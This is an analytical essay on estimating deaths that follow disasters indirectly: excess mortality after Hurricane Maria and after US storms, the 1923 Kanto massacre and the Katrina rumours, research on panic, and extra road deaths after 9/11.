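Soon after the survey appeared, the government released registry data listing 11,375 deaths from all causes from September to December. Assuming 75 deaths a day, about 1,400 of these occurred in the first 19 days of September, before Maria, which leaves roughly 10,000 after it. The survey's rate implies about 12,100 deaths over the same period after the hurricane. Unless about 2,000 deaths went unregistered, the survey's central estimate was too high, but the registry's figure is well inside the survey's interval.

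Researchers at George Washington University used these records to fit a statistical model to deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for season, age, sex and how developed each municipality was. They then used the model to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane.

| | September–October | September–December | September–February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 5,921 | 11,375 | 16,608 |
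| Predicted deaths | 4,650 | 9,277 | 13,633 |
| Excess | 1,271 | 2,098 | 2,975 |

The predicted number of deaths depends heavily on how many people were still on the island. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months* puts the number who left at 241,251. Suppose that 100 people would normally die in a month, and that 8% of the population leaves. If the people who left had an average risk of dying, the expected number of deaths falls to 92. If 110 people then die, the excess is 18, but an analyst who ignores emigration will report 10.

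In the household survey, the people who had left because of the hurricane had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who had stayed or died. Because those who left were mostly young, their departure reduces expected deaths by much less than 8%. The model accounts for age, but the researchers had to infer the number and type of emigrants from transport statistics and a survey of airline passengers.

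Puerto Rico Report's *Excess Deaths in Puerto Rico* describes a count from the same registry that found 1,139 excess deaths, all before December. The figure is lower partly because the researchers did not adjust for the population lost to emigration, and partly because they added nothing for December, when deaths were above average but within the normal range.

| Count | Period | Deaths (95% interval) | Baseline | Treatment of emigration |
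|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official toll | to December 2017 | 64 | None; individual certification | Not needed |
| Kishore and colleagues | 20 September–31 December | 4,645 (793–8,498) | Official death rate in the same months of 2016 | Rate from surveyed households, applied to one fixed population |
| George Washington University | September–February | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | Model of deaths from 2010 to 2017 | Emigrants subtracted month by month |

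The survey and the registry study cover different periods, so 4,645 should be compared with 2,098, not 2,975. The registry study is much more precise because it used every recorded death. Carlos Santos-Burgoa, who led it, told TIME that a household survey is like a political poll, while his team's data were like the election result.

Its narrow interval is still a little misleading. If the predicted total were 3% too low, perhaps because fewer people had left than the researchers thought, the excess would fall by about 400, to below the bottom of the interval. The figures also start on 1 September, so they may include a few deaths from Irma.

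If the first toll of 64 was the full number of direct deaths, secondary deaths outnumbered direct deaths by about 45 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower, because a system that missed so many secondary deaths may have missed some direct ones too.

### Deaths up to 14 years after a storm

Both studies of Maria counted deaths only in the first months after the storm. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (Young and Hsiang, 2024) looks for deaths up to 20 years after each of the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the mainland United States between 1930 and 2015. It estimates that the average storm led to between 7,000 and 11,000 excess deaths, while government records show an average of 24 direct deaths. In total, it attributes 3.6 to 5.7 million deaths to the storms, or 3.2% to 5.1% of all deaths in the affected states from 1950 to 2015.

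The average storm in the study killed more people than Maria because mainland storms affect much larger populations. Its death rate was lower, at about 37 per 100,000 people in each state it reached, spread over 14 years, compared with about 90 per 100,000 in six months for Maria.

The main difficulty is that the effects of different storms overlap. Florida has rarely had time to recover from one storm before the next, so a death in 1995 might reflect storms in 1985, 1992 and 1994. Young and Hsiang separate these effects by *deconvolution*, a signal-processing technique. It assumes that every storm has the same pattern of effects over time, larger or smaller according to its wind speed, and that the effects of different storms add up.

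In an invented example, a storm of strength 2 arrives in year 1 and a storm of strength 1 in year 2. The analyst knows the dates, the strengths and the totals in the bottom row, and must work out the rest.

| Excess deaths | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first storm | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| From the second storm | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

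The first storm must have caused all 20 deaths in year 1, so a storm causes 10 deaths per unit of strength in its first year. The second storm therefore caused 10 of the 50 deaths in year 2. That leaves 40 for the first storm, or 20 per unit of strength in a storm's second year. The same reasoning gives 10 per unit in the third year. Real death rates are noisy, so Young and Hsiang used a computer to find the pattern that best fitted thousands of storm strikes at once.

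They compared each state with itself over time. They also adjusted for each state's seasons, temperatures and long-term trend in mortality, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as a flu epidemic.

Deaths rose in the month of the storm and kept rising for nearly six years. They then declined, returning to normal after 172 months, a little over 14 years. Young and Hsiang had expected the effect to last six months or a year, so they suspected an error in their calculations.

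### Testing with false storms

To check that the method was not producing deaths out of nothing, they gave it false storm records. They did this in four ways, 1,000 times each:

- They scattered the storms at random over all states and months.
- They left each state its own storms but shuffled the dates.
- They kept the dates but shuffled the storms among the states.
- They gave each state the complete storm history of another state.

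False storms, created by shuffling the records, should have no effect on deaths, and in all four tests the average estimate was almost exactly zero. Depending on the test, between 0.1% and 1.2% of the shuffled records gave a pattern as strong as the real one. There was also no sign that deaths rose before a storm arrived, as they might if something other than the storm were causing the increase. Simpler versions of the model failed at least one of these tests.

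However, shuffling removes any correlation between storms and deaths, including one that the storms did not cause. If health in the south-east worsened for other reasons a few years after busy hurricane periods, the real data would show an apparent effect that would be absent from the shuffled data. When Young and Hsiang allowed each of three regions its own monthly fluctuations, the estimate became slightly smaller and much less precise.

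### Infants conceived after the storm

Infants had by far the largest increase in risk of any age group. Young and Hsiang found that 99% of the extra infant deaths came more than 21 months after the storm. These children had not been conceived when the storm hit, since pregnancy and the first year of life together last about 21 months. Scientific American's *Hurricanes Kill People for Years after the Initial Disaster* (2024) reverses this finding, reporting that almost all of the infant deaths came within two years.

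If the finding is right, the storm must have harmed these children through what it did to their families and communities. Young and Hsiang suggest several ways in which a storm could cause deaths years later:

- Families spend their savings on repairs and have less for health care.
- Working-age relatives move away, leaving older people without support.
- State and local governments cut health spending to pay for rebuilding.
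- Floods spread chemicals, or ecological changes spread disease.
- Long-lasting stress damages people's health.

In Beltran's interview *Why Hurricanes Are Much—Much—Deadlier Than Official Death Counts Suggest*, Young gives the example of mothers who may get less prenatal care because they have spent their savings on repairing their homes or replacing their cars. None of these possible causes involves panic, and repairing a damaged home is sensible. All of them are conjectures, because the study did not measure savings, budgets or stress. Death certificates do little to test them, because 59% of the excess deaths are in a category for remaining causes, which includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death.

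### How far to trust the estimate

The range of 7,000 to 11,000 shows only how the answer changes between versions of the model, and is not a confidence interval. The main estimate of the effect, 5.37 deaths per 100,000 for each metre per second of wind, has a standard error of about 1.8, so a 95% interval would be proportionally wider, from about a third of the estimate to about five-thirds of it.

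Small errors in the trend could also substantially change the estimate. The 37 deaths per 100,000 from an average storm are spread over 172 months, or about 0.2 a month, in states where roughly 75 people per 100,000 die every month. If the model set a state's normal death rate too low by 0.1 a month after a storm, the error would add up to 17 deaths per 100,000 over that period, nearly half of the estimated effect. Such errors would bias the overall result only if they followed storms fairly consistently across states, and the shuffling tests make it unlikely that this happened by chance.

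In the *Peer Review File* (2024), which *Nature* published with the article, one referee objects that storms do not strike at random, since June in Texas is not comparable with August in North Carolina. The shuffling tests largely answer this objection. The referee also worries about using one average wind speed for a whole state and asks for a check with county data, which go back to at least the mid-1980s. Young and Hsiang reply in the article that those records are too short for studying effects over 20 years. That is true, but 30 years of county data could still show whether deaths climb for the first five or six years, as the main result implies.

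The study also measures storms only by their wind, although water often does more damage. Wind speed accounts for only about 31% of the variation in rainfall between storms. Another referee, who had helped to study deaths after Maria, pointed out that the averaging makes Connecticut's storms look much more severe than Texas's. The referee thought the estimate might well be too low, because a measure based on wind would barely capture slow, wet storms. Random errors in measuring storms do usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

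The effect of migration is harder to predict. The same referee expected migration to hide deaths, because the worst-hit people move away and die in other states. But if those who leave are mostly young and healthy, as they were in Puerto Rico, the death rate among those who remain will rise even if nobody dies earlier. Young and Hsiang argue that too few people move after storms for migration to explain their result.

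The results for infants are the hardest to believe. They imply that storms caused a quarter of all infant deaths in the mainland United States. Young and Hsiang note that without these deaths, infant mortality in the states that storms reach would fall from 112 to 83 per 100,000, close to the 88 in states that never have them. They see this as support for their estimate, but it could equally be a reason to doubt it, because it would mean that poverty and poor access to health care explain none of the gap.

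Eugenio Paglino, a demographer who was not involved, told Scientific American that the numbers seemed large at first but that the checks were thorough. He wanted research on what was causing the deaths. Storms very probably keep killing people long after the official count ends, but the evidence for millions of deaths comes from one statistical model, and nobody has yet traced the deaths to their causes.

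### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

Paglino and colleagues later estimated excess mortality from the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles. The official toll was 31, according to CBS News' *L.A. fires led to more than 400 additional deaths, study finds* (2025). KION reports that 6,371 people died in Los Angeles County from 5 January to 1 February, 440 more than the expected 5,931.

A slight error in the long-term trend matters much less over four weeks than over 14 years, but a four-week count misses anyone who died later. The choice of baseline still matters. HealthDay's *440 Deaths in Los Angeles County Reported Due to January 2025 Wildfires* (2025) explains that the researchers used 2018, 2019 and 2024 and left out 2020 to 2023, which the Covid-19 pandemic had distorted. If they set the expected number just 2% too low, perhaps because flu was worse than in the baseline years, the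 excess would really be about 320, still ten times the official toll.

Not all of the 440 deaths were secondary harm. In Boston University's *Death Count for 2025 LA County Wildfires Likely Higher than Records Show*, senior author Andrew Stokes lists smoke, disrupted care and strain on the health system as possible causes. Smoke is part of the fire, so deaths from breathing it are direct harm, even if no official connected them with the fire. The count of excess deaths does not separate these from deaths caused by disrupted care, and Stokes told Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* that "we can't really explain why" the people died. He suggested that reporters call the coroner's office and local doctors to find out.

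## Tokyo, 1923, and New Orleans, 2005: rumours of disorder and the violence that followed

The Great Kanto earthquake struck Tokyo and Yokohama just before noon on 1 September 1923 and killed about 105,000 people. According to Setagaya City's *関東大震災の記録* (2023), fire caused nine in ten deaths, partly because households were cooking lunch when it struck. Kyodo News' *関東大震災* describes the worst single loss, at a former army clothing depot in Tokyo, where 38,000 people who had taken refuge burned to death. Many had brought carts piled with belongings, which jammed the escape routes and caught fire.

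Japan ruled Korea at the time, and in the days after the earthquake false rumours spread that Koreans were setting the fires and poisoning the wells. Japanese civilians, police and soldiers killed at least several hundred Koreans, and probably several thousand. They also murdered hundreds of Chinese labourers and some Japanese.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, stories spread of gangs murdering and raping people in the city's shelters. Most of these stories were also false. They led to far fewer deaths than the rumours in Tokyo, but they changed what police and soldiers did while residents were still waiting for rescue.

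### How the rumours grew in Tokyo

In *1923 関東大震災報告書* (2009), a Japanese government committee on the lessons of past disasters used police records to reconstruct the rumours. The first, at about one in the afternoon, were that Mount Fuji had erupted, that a tsunami was coming and that another earthquake would follow. By three o'clock people were saying that socialists and Koreans were starting fires. Local police looked into some of the early rumours and found nothing. In the Atago district they posted guards at six in the evening and withdrew them an hour later.

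The rumours grew much worse on 2 September. By the end of 1 September, eight of the capital's roughly 60 police stations had recorded rumours. Seven more did so the next morning, and another 28 that afternoon. The stories also became more detailed. In one false story, 2,000 Koreans with guns and swords had crossed the railway bridge at Rokugo, and in another, also false, 3,000 had crossed the Tama River and were fighting the residents.

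People had few ways to check these stories. The telephones were dead, and the city had almost no newspapers for three days. Few residents had ever seen a fire burn for more than a few hours, so arson seemed a reasonable explanation for one that burned for days. Exploding gas pipes sounded like bombs. Milkmen and the men who emptied latrines had chalked marks on walls to keep track of their customers, and frightened residents mistook the marks for a code showing where to poison and burn.

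The committee treats the rumours as people's attempts to make sense of an urgent situation, and rejects the older theory that the crowd had lost its reason. The committee's view explains why people wanted an answer, but not why so many blamed Koreans. The Japanese public knew that Koreans resented colonial rule, and newspapers had printed stories about Korean plotters for years. One appeared in the *Asahi* on the morning of the earthquake.

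### How officials and newspapers spread them

Historians have argued over whether the rumours began with officials or the public. *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry* (2022), an article on the violence in central Tokyo, notes that both camps agree that the authorities then spread them. The Home Ministry warned police stations nationwide that Koreans were plotting violent crimes and riots. According to Zoom Japan's *The dark side of the earthquake*, the message also went to government agencies and newspapers, which passed it on to the public.

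Late in the afternoon of 2 September, Tokyo's police headquarters told its stations to crack down on troublemakers, citing arrests in two districts. About an hour later it told them to crush any that appeared. At six the next morning it began handing out leaflets asking people not to attack Koreans. One said that most of the stories were false. Another, with a print run of 30,000, said that some Koreans had misbehaved but that strict policing had stopped it. Anyone who already believed the rumours could easily take either leaflet as confirmation.

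*The 8 p.m. Battle Cry* goes further and argues that the authorities deliberately staged the scare to turn homeless people's anger away from the state. Rice riots had swept Japan five years earlier, and officials feared more. The police recorded a decision on the afternoon of 2 September to run a "grand propaganda operation". Tokyo's police commissioner later praised his "propaganda forces" and said that the riots he feared most had been stopped before they could start.

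That is good evidence that police leaders knowingly spread warnings and were pleased with the result. It is weaker evidence of a single plan, because some of the propaganda consisted of denials and some officials were clearly terrified. An officer at the Funabashi naval radio station, about 20 km east of the palace, broadcast appeals for reinforcements against nonexistent Korean troops. He later complained that nobody had told him about the propaganda in Tokyo. Whatever the motive, official warnings gave people a reason to believe rumours they might otherwise have doubted.

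Nishimura found in *関東大震災下における朝鮮人の帰還* that newspapers outside the disaster area printed the rumours as fact, and that people in those regions also attacked Koreans. But the papers did not report the massacres until the Justice Ministry announced them on 20 October, according to another of Nishimura's articles. In *Record of the 1923 Kanto Earthquake in the Northwest of Saitama Prefecture*, Shinoda and Arai found no record of shaking damage in five municipalities. Refugees from Tokyo and a newspaper article brought the rumours there, and crowds in several of these municipalities then carried out some of the worst massacres of the disaster.

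### How the killings happened

Residents formed armed patrols almost everywhere that had not burned. *Lessons from the Great Kantō Earthquake* (2023) cites a police count of 562 such groups in the capital by mid-September. The patrols stopped and questioned passers-by, and a strong regional accent could be enough to get a man killed. By the Justice Ministry's count, civilians killed 58 Japanese they had mistaken for Koreans, but the committee found that in at least one of these cases the killers knew their victim was Japanese and murdered him for hiding Koreans.

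Police custody often failed to protect people. Five attacks on Koreans whom officers were escorting or sheltering account for about 81 of the 233 Korean deaths in the ministry's count. Attackers in Chiba Prefecture killed another 54 who were under escort to the authorities. The ministry's count probably exaggerates the share of such deaths, because prosecutors had decided to concentrate on crowds that defied the police.

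Police and soldiers also killed people. On 3 September, soldiers and policemen were moving about 30 Koreans near Eitai Bridge when the prisoners tried to escape. Seventeen jumped into the river, and the soldiers shot them at the policemen's request. Refugees and policemen beat others to death. The same afternoon, in the Oshima district, a crowd and police killed about 200 people whom the army recorded as Koreans. Foreign Ministry files show that the police privately put the number at around 300 and identified the victims as Chinese labourers. In November the prime minister and four of his ministers decided to conceal the massacre completely.

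In other cases the killers used the confusion to get rid of people they already hated. Soldiers killed ten socialists inside Kameido police station. On 16 September, when the worst was over, a captain in the military police murdered the anarchist Osugi Sakae along with Osugi's partner and nephew.

"Panic" describes little of this well, because the killers were not fleeing. They organized patrols, set up checkpoints and took orders from retired officers, and many thought they were defending their neighbours. Dragging prisoners out of a police station to kill them did resemble panic in that it showed no regard for others and made nobody safer.

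### How many people died

The estimates of Korean deaths, which the committee reviews, differ by a factor of nearly 30.

| Count | Koreans killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Ministry, November 1923 | 233 | Deaths in cases that prosecutors brought against civilians |
| Tokyo office of Korea's colonial government | About 813 | Officials' own confidential inquiries |
| Korean relief group, October 1923 | About 2,613 | Lists of places and numbers |
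| Same group, final report | 6,661 | The same kind of lists, with large additions |

The ministry's figure is far too low because it leaves out all killings by soldiers and every killing for which prosecutors charged nobody. Even colonial officials did not believe the government's early numbers.

The highest figure may be an overcount because it includes 1,795 people in Kanagawa Prefecture whose bodies the investigators could not find, and 2,256 whom they added at the end, recorded only by prefecture. Without these two groups the total is 2,610, almost the same as the interim count. The historian Yamada Shoji found that, at least in Saitama, the count agrees better with other evidence when the late additions are left out. But some of the extra deaths are probably real. Yokohama, the capital of Kanagawa, had almost no working police, and prosecutors there charged people with only two killings,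 although residents' memoirs describe many more.

The researcher Niki Fumiko compared four lists of names and counted 656 Chinese victims dead and 11 missing. Official records add nearly 90 Japanese victims. With the interim count for Koreans, the total is about 3,400, or 3% of the 105,000 who died in the earthquake and fires. With the highest Korean count, it is about 7,400, or 7%. The killings in official records alone total about 578, or roughly 0.5%. The committee's estimate is between one and several percent.

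The death toll is still a political matter. According to Unseen Japan's *Kanto Massacre*, a memorial stone in Tokyo puts it at more than 6,000, and the Cabinet Office has distanced itself from the 2009 report, saying that university researchers wrote it.

On any of these counts, violence accounted for a small part of the disaster's total harm but a much larger part of the harm to Koreans, who were a small minority. The death toll also leaves out the harm to everyone else when the turmoil disrupted relief work. The committee considers that harm significant but does not try to measure it.

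### New Orleans: the reports and the later findings

Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. The levees failed, most of New Orleans flooded, and tens of thousands of people crowded into the Superdome stadium and the convention center. In *Metaphors Matter*, Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) examined how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* described residents' behaviour over the following two weeks. They looked for frames, the familiar storylines journalists use to select and arrange facts.

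At first the newspapers described the events as if they were a riot, with looters running wild and armed thugs in control of the convention center. Within days they were describing a war zone and comparing the city to Iraq. News photographs showed black people "looting" and white people "finding" supplies when they were doing the same thing. Tierney and colleagues chose typical passages, so their study shows that these storylines were prominent but not how much of the coverage they made up.

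Reporters from the *Times-Picayune* rechecked the stories in late September. Officials had prepared for 200 bodies at the Superdome, but there were six. Four people had died of natural causes, one of a drug overdose and one in an apparent suicide. Four more bodies were at the convention center, and only one seemed to be that of a murder victim. The district attorney knew of four murders in the city in the week after the storm. That was about the usual weekly number for New Orleans, but most of the population had left, so the rate per person was probably higher than normal.

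These findings are strong evidence against mass murder, because hundreds of bodies are hard to overlook, but they are weaker evidence against other crimes. Tierney and colleagues quote a commentator who said a month after the storm that nobody had corroborated a single rape at either building. But the police were barely functioning and buses had scattered the victims across the country, so some assaults could easily have gone unrecorded. Looting certainly happened, though Tierney and colleagues wrote in early 2006 that there were no solid data on how much there was, who did it, or whether floodwater would have ruined the goods anyway.

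### What the reports did to the rescue

Governor Kathleen Blanco had at first said that search and rescue came before everything else. Two days after the storm hit, the mayor ordered police to stop searching and go after looters, the *Washington Post* reported, although people were still trapped by the water. Tierney and colleagues argue that the decision directly affected the chances of survival of people who were stranded and dying. This seems very likely, but nobody has worked out how many people died because of it.

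They blame news coverage and rumour for the change of priorities. But officials were also a source of the stories. The police superintendent told reporters that armed thugs held the convention center and had driven off 88 of his officers. Reporters who could not get inside printed what he said, and other officials acted on it. When a thousand National Guard military police went in, they searched hundreds of evacuees for weapons, drugs and alcohol before letting them wait for buses.

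*A Failure of Initiative*, a 2006 report by a House of Representatives committee, concluded that exaggerated accounts of violence had delayed relief by frightening away truck and bus drivers. On 1 September, police from the suburb of Gretna and other agencies blocked a bridge over the Mississippi and turned back people trying to walk out of New Orleans. Gretna's police chief said afterwards that opening the bridge would have left his town looted and burned.

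The police killed some residents. On 4 September, officers responding to a radio call that colleagues were under fire drove to the Danziger Bridge and shot six unarmed people, killing James Brissette, who was 17, and Ronald Madison, a 40-year-old man with a mental disability. Five former officers pleaded guilty in 2016, one of them only to his part in the cover-up. In Algiers Point, a neighbourhood that had not flooded, white residents armed themselves and barricaded the streets. One later admitted firing a shotgun at three black men.

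Police and vigilantes killed fewer than ten people in documented cases, while the storm killed roughly a thousand in Louisiana. The number who died because rescuers came late could be close to zero or much larger than the number of documented killings.

### When people do panic

The stories from New Orleans were easy to believe because most people expect others to behave badly in a disaster. Sociologists have been testing this expectation since the late 1940s, when US federal agencies paid them to find out whether Americans would panic in a nuclear attack. According to Tierney and colleagues, researchers had concluded by the 1960s that panic was not a problem in disasters. Victims did much of the search and rescue themselves, and crime usually fell.

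Quarantelli, who worked on the early field studies, looked for the exceptions. In 1954 he proposed that people flee in panic when they think they may soon be trapped, feel powerless to stop the danger, and believe they can depend only on themselves. A fire in a crowded nightclub with one visible exit might meet all three conditions, but a flood or a power cut that lasts for weeks rarely does.

Even deadly crushes often happen without panic. Eleven people died in a crowd waiting to enter a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979, and newspapers called it a stampede. Norris Johnson, who studied witnesses' statements to the police for a 1987 article, found that many people had tried to help those who had fallen, though they could barely move themselves. Those at the back kept pushing forward because they couldn't see what was happening at the front. Such deaths depend on how tightly people are packed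 and how many doors are open, so people might have died even in a calmer crowd.

To learn why strangers help one another, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including sinking ships and football crushes. Survivors who came to feel part of a group with the people around them described more helping than those who did not. The psychologists think shared danger itself creates this feeling.

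This evidence relies heavily on what survivors remember and are willing to say. People who died cannot be interviewed, and those who trampled a stranger are unlikely to volunteer. This probably makes crowds look somewhat kinder than they were. It is less likely to have hidden widespread panic, since survivors would have little reason to protect others who behaved badly. The location of the research is a more serious limitation. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, says that panic is quite rare "at least in the United States", and the early studies mostly covered places where outside help arrived quickly.

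### Disorder that was real

Large-scale looting is unusual after disasters, but it can happen when help does not arrive. In 1989, Hurricane Hugo destroyed most of the buildings on the Caribbean island of St Croix, and large-scale looting followed. Quarantelli investigated because this was so unusual and because nothing similar had happened in the other places that Hugo hit. As Tierney and colleagues summarize his explanation, the island's government had almost stopped working and nobody knew when help would come. St Croix also had a high crime rate and bitter divisions of class and race before the storm.

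Yokohama in 1923 was similar. The committee reports that hungry survivors and armed gangs looted the customs warehouses, and most of the cargo was gone by the time the army arrived on 5 or 6 September. More than 500 rifles, some of them on loan, also went missing from the city's schools. Relief ships had reached the port early, but their supplies could not be used properly until soldiers restored order, so dismissing looting as a myth would not have helped people there.

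The committee notes that residents looted mostly in towns that had received almost no official relief, and that they took goods from public facilities such as customs sheds and railway stations. Deliveries of food and water might have prevented much of the looting.

The massacre is harder to reconcile with the view that disasters bring people together. Tokyo's residents did cooperate, but some of them did so to murder Koreans. The solidarity that Drury and colleagues describe depends on whom people see as part of their group, and many Japanese in 1923 did not see Koreans that way.

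### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) shift attention from the public to the people in charge, arguing that elites may fear public panic, cause panic in others, or panic themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax letters, and describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". The examples show that these things happen, but not how often.

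The officer at Funabashi panicked, or came close to it, and his superiors caused fear in others. San Francisco's mayor clearly feared the public after the 1906 earthquake, when he ordered police and soldiers to shoot looters on sight. He had no legal power to give the order, and soldiers shot dead at least two people.

The assumption can also persist in official plans. In 1960 and 1962, Japanese police and military analysts studied the 1923 disaster to prepare for Tokyo's next earthquake. *Lessons from the Great Kantō Earthquake* recounts that they expected vigilantes, hooligans and political agitators. The 1960 study discussed taking Koreans into custody, and the 1962 study blamed vigilantes in Tokyo for only about 20 Korean deaths. The analysts gave little thought to the possibility that police and soldiers had contributed to the violence. The security forces later dropped this approach,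 at least in public, and concentrated on search and rescue.

"Elite panic" can become as careless a label as "panic" if it means any use of force that turned out badly. We should judge officials as we judge a family fleeing a fire, by what they knew and whether the action was likely to help. By that standard, sending troops to Yokohama was sensible. Taking police off rescue work in New Orleans was not, because officials knew people were trapped by the flood and had only unconfirmed reports of violence.

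### What an estimate should assume about disorder

Anyone forecasting the harm from a disaster should start by assuming that most people will behave reasonably and many will help, and should not add a standard allowance for deaths in mass panic. If a crush is likely because thousands of people must leave through a few gates, the forecaster should use the width of the gates and the size of the crowd to calculate the deaths.

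Estimates of secondary harm should include looting where the authorities may be absent for days, particularly if inequality and crime were already severe. They should count the value of goods that would otherwise have survived, plus any delay to relief. Food that people take from a shop about to flood adds almost nothing to the loss.

Massacres need separate treatment because they are rare and potentially very large. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst estimates a one in 50 chance of violence on the scale of Tokyo's, which would add 3% to the deaths. This raises the average toll by only 0.06%, which looks negligible, so the analyst should report the bad case alongside the average. Such violence is more likely where the public already regards a minority as an enemy and reliable news has stopped, and more likely still if officials repeat the rumours.

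The estimate should also include harm from attempts to keep order, which planners tend to treat purely as a benefit. Police who are guarding shops can't rescue people from roofs, and a roadblock can stop ambulances as well as looters. There is no figure for this harm in New Orleans. A range for it would start near zero and rise with the number of people awaiting rescue and how long they wait.

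## The attacks of 11 September 2001: avoided flights, road deaths and economic loss

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed about 3,000 people. Over the following months many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is much more dangerous. In the Los Angeles Times (2004), the psychologist David Myers recalled a calculation from late 2001 that if Americans flew 20% less and drove half the miles they no longer flew, about 800 more would die on the roads in the next year.

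According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's dread hypothesis, people avoided flying because they dreaded another attack, some of them drove instead, and some of those drivers died in crashes. Air travel was 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier. It is harder to establish whether people drove instead and died as a result, because nobody recorded which drivers would otherwise have flown.

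### The risk of one trip

In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan compared the risk of death from flying and driving. For flying, they divided the number of passengers killed on ten major US airlines from 1992 to 2001 (433, including those on the hijacked planes) by the number of passenger journeys. The length of a flight hardly affects the risk, since nearly all fatal accidents happen around take-off or landing. For driving, they used the death rate of drivers on rural interstate highways, the safest roads. The average non-stop flight covered 1,157 km.

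| Trip of 1,157 km | Calculation | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop flight | 433 ÷ (54,061,237 flights × 101.9 passengers) | 1 in 12.7 million |
| Drive on rural interstates | 1,157 km × 4.4 deaths per billion km | 1 in 196,000 |

Driving was about 65 times as risky as flying. A sober, careful driver would face less risk than average, but probably not 65 times less. Nobody knew in September 2001 how many more attacks would follow, so past statistics might not have reflected the future risk of flying. However, hijackings on the same scale would have had to happen about once a month for ten years to make flying as dangerous as driving.

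People who chose to drive were therefore almost certainly wrong about the risk, but they weren't panicking. They had time to think, and they expected driving to be safer.

### How many more people died on the roads

Gigerenzer first tested the hypothesis in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), using data on road deaths from the last three months of 2001. There were 353 more deaths than the average for the same months in the previous five years. Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the test to a full year.

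Before the attacks, Americans were driving about 0.9% more each month than in the same month a year earlier. That growth rose to around 3% for the 12 months after the attacks, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstates, where people drive long distances, growth rose from 1% before the attacks to 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

Fatal crashes increased over the same period. For each month, Gigerenzer took the 1996 to 2000 average and added nine, because early 2001 had about nine more fatal crashes a month than that average. There were 317 more fatal crashes than this baseline from October to December 2001 and 1,188 more from January to September 2002, a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 additional deaths.

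The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used a statistical model instead of an average, adjusting for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. They used deaths involving commercial vehicles as a control, because truck drivers had not been choosing between driving and flying (*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, 2007). In 2009 they published estimates of 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total as the effect faded.

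Sivak and Flannagan projected road deaths from the trend between 2000 and the first eight months of 2001. They found 1,018 more deaths than expected in the last three months of 2001, an increase of 9% (University of Michigan, *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving*, 2004).

| Estimate | Period | Baseline | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, first study | October–December 2001 | Average of the same months, 1996–2000 | 353 |
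| Sivak and Flannagan | October–December 2001 | Trend from 2000 to 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock and colleagues | October–December 2001 | Statistical model | About 980 |
| Gigerenzer, second study | October 2001–September 2002 | Five-year average plus nine crashes a month | 1,595 |
| Blalock and colleagues | Until the effect faded | Statistical model | Up to 2,300 |

The first three rows cover the same three months, but the largest estimate is nearly three times the smallest. If 1,018 excess deaths are 9% more than expected, the expected number was about 11,300. Raising that baseline by only 6% would reduce the excess to about 340, close to Gigerenzer's first figure.

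Gigerenzer points out that 1,595 road deaths is six times the 256 deaths he gives for the four planes. That comparison leaves out people killed on the ground. Even the highest estimate of road deaths is below the attacks' full death toll.

### Were the victims people who would have flown?

A critique of Gigerenzer's first study, subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, argues that national totals cannot show why particular people died. People flew less and road deaths rose, but those killed on the roads may never have considered flying.

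The figures for rural interstates support this objection. In 2000, 1,511 drivers died on them. If traffic there rose by 4% for a whole year and the death rate stayed the same, about 60 more drivers would die. Deaths among passengers and on the more dangerous roads at either end of a long trip would add to this, but 60 is far below 1,595.

Sivak and Flannagan found that deaths on rural interstates rose by just 1% more than expected in late 2001, although traffic there rose by 4%. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths, and a disproportionate share of the extra deaths were of pedestrians and cyclists. Long-distance driving in place of flying is unlikely to explain such deaths.

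In *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) looked at the same three months as Gigerenzer's first study and found no significant national increase in miles driven or road deaths. In the Northeast, however, road deaths rose significantly, as did fatal accidents in which someone received an alcohol- or drug-related citation. Su and colleagues suggest that people who lived closer to the attacks were under more stress and drove less safely.

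Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with data from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. They pointed out that the earlier study's test of miles driven used only nine data points, so it had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the data. In their own analysis, monthly driving per inhabitant rose by about 27 miles in late 2001 from a year earlier, compared with a usual rise of 10. The increase was larger in states with more highway per inhabitant and, to a lesser extent, in states closer to New York.

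Deaths tended to rise more in states where driving rose more. The correlation was 0.42, so changes in driving accounted for only about 18% of the variation between states. Deaths per mile also increased, by 4.2% nationally and 10.7% in the Northeast, which fits the stress explanation.

The two explanations are compatible, and Blalock and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. They found that miles driven rose by 4.8% and deaths by 8.5%. If deaths rise in proportion to driving, the extra miles account for 4.8/8.5 of the 327 extra deaths a month, or about 185. The other 140 or so must have come from more dangerous driving, riskier roads or something else. Deaths from stressed or drunken driving after the attacks would still be secondary harm, but better information about the safety of flying would have prevented few of them.

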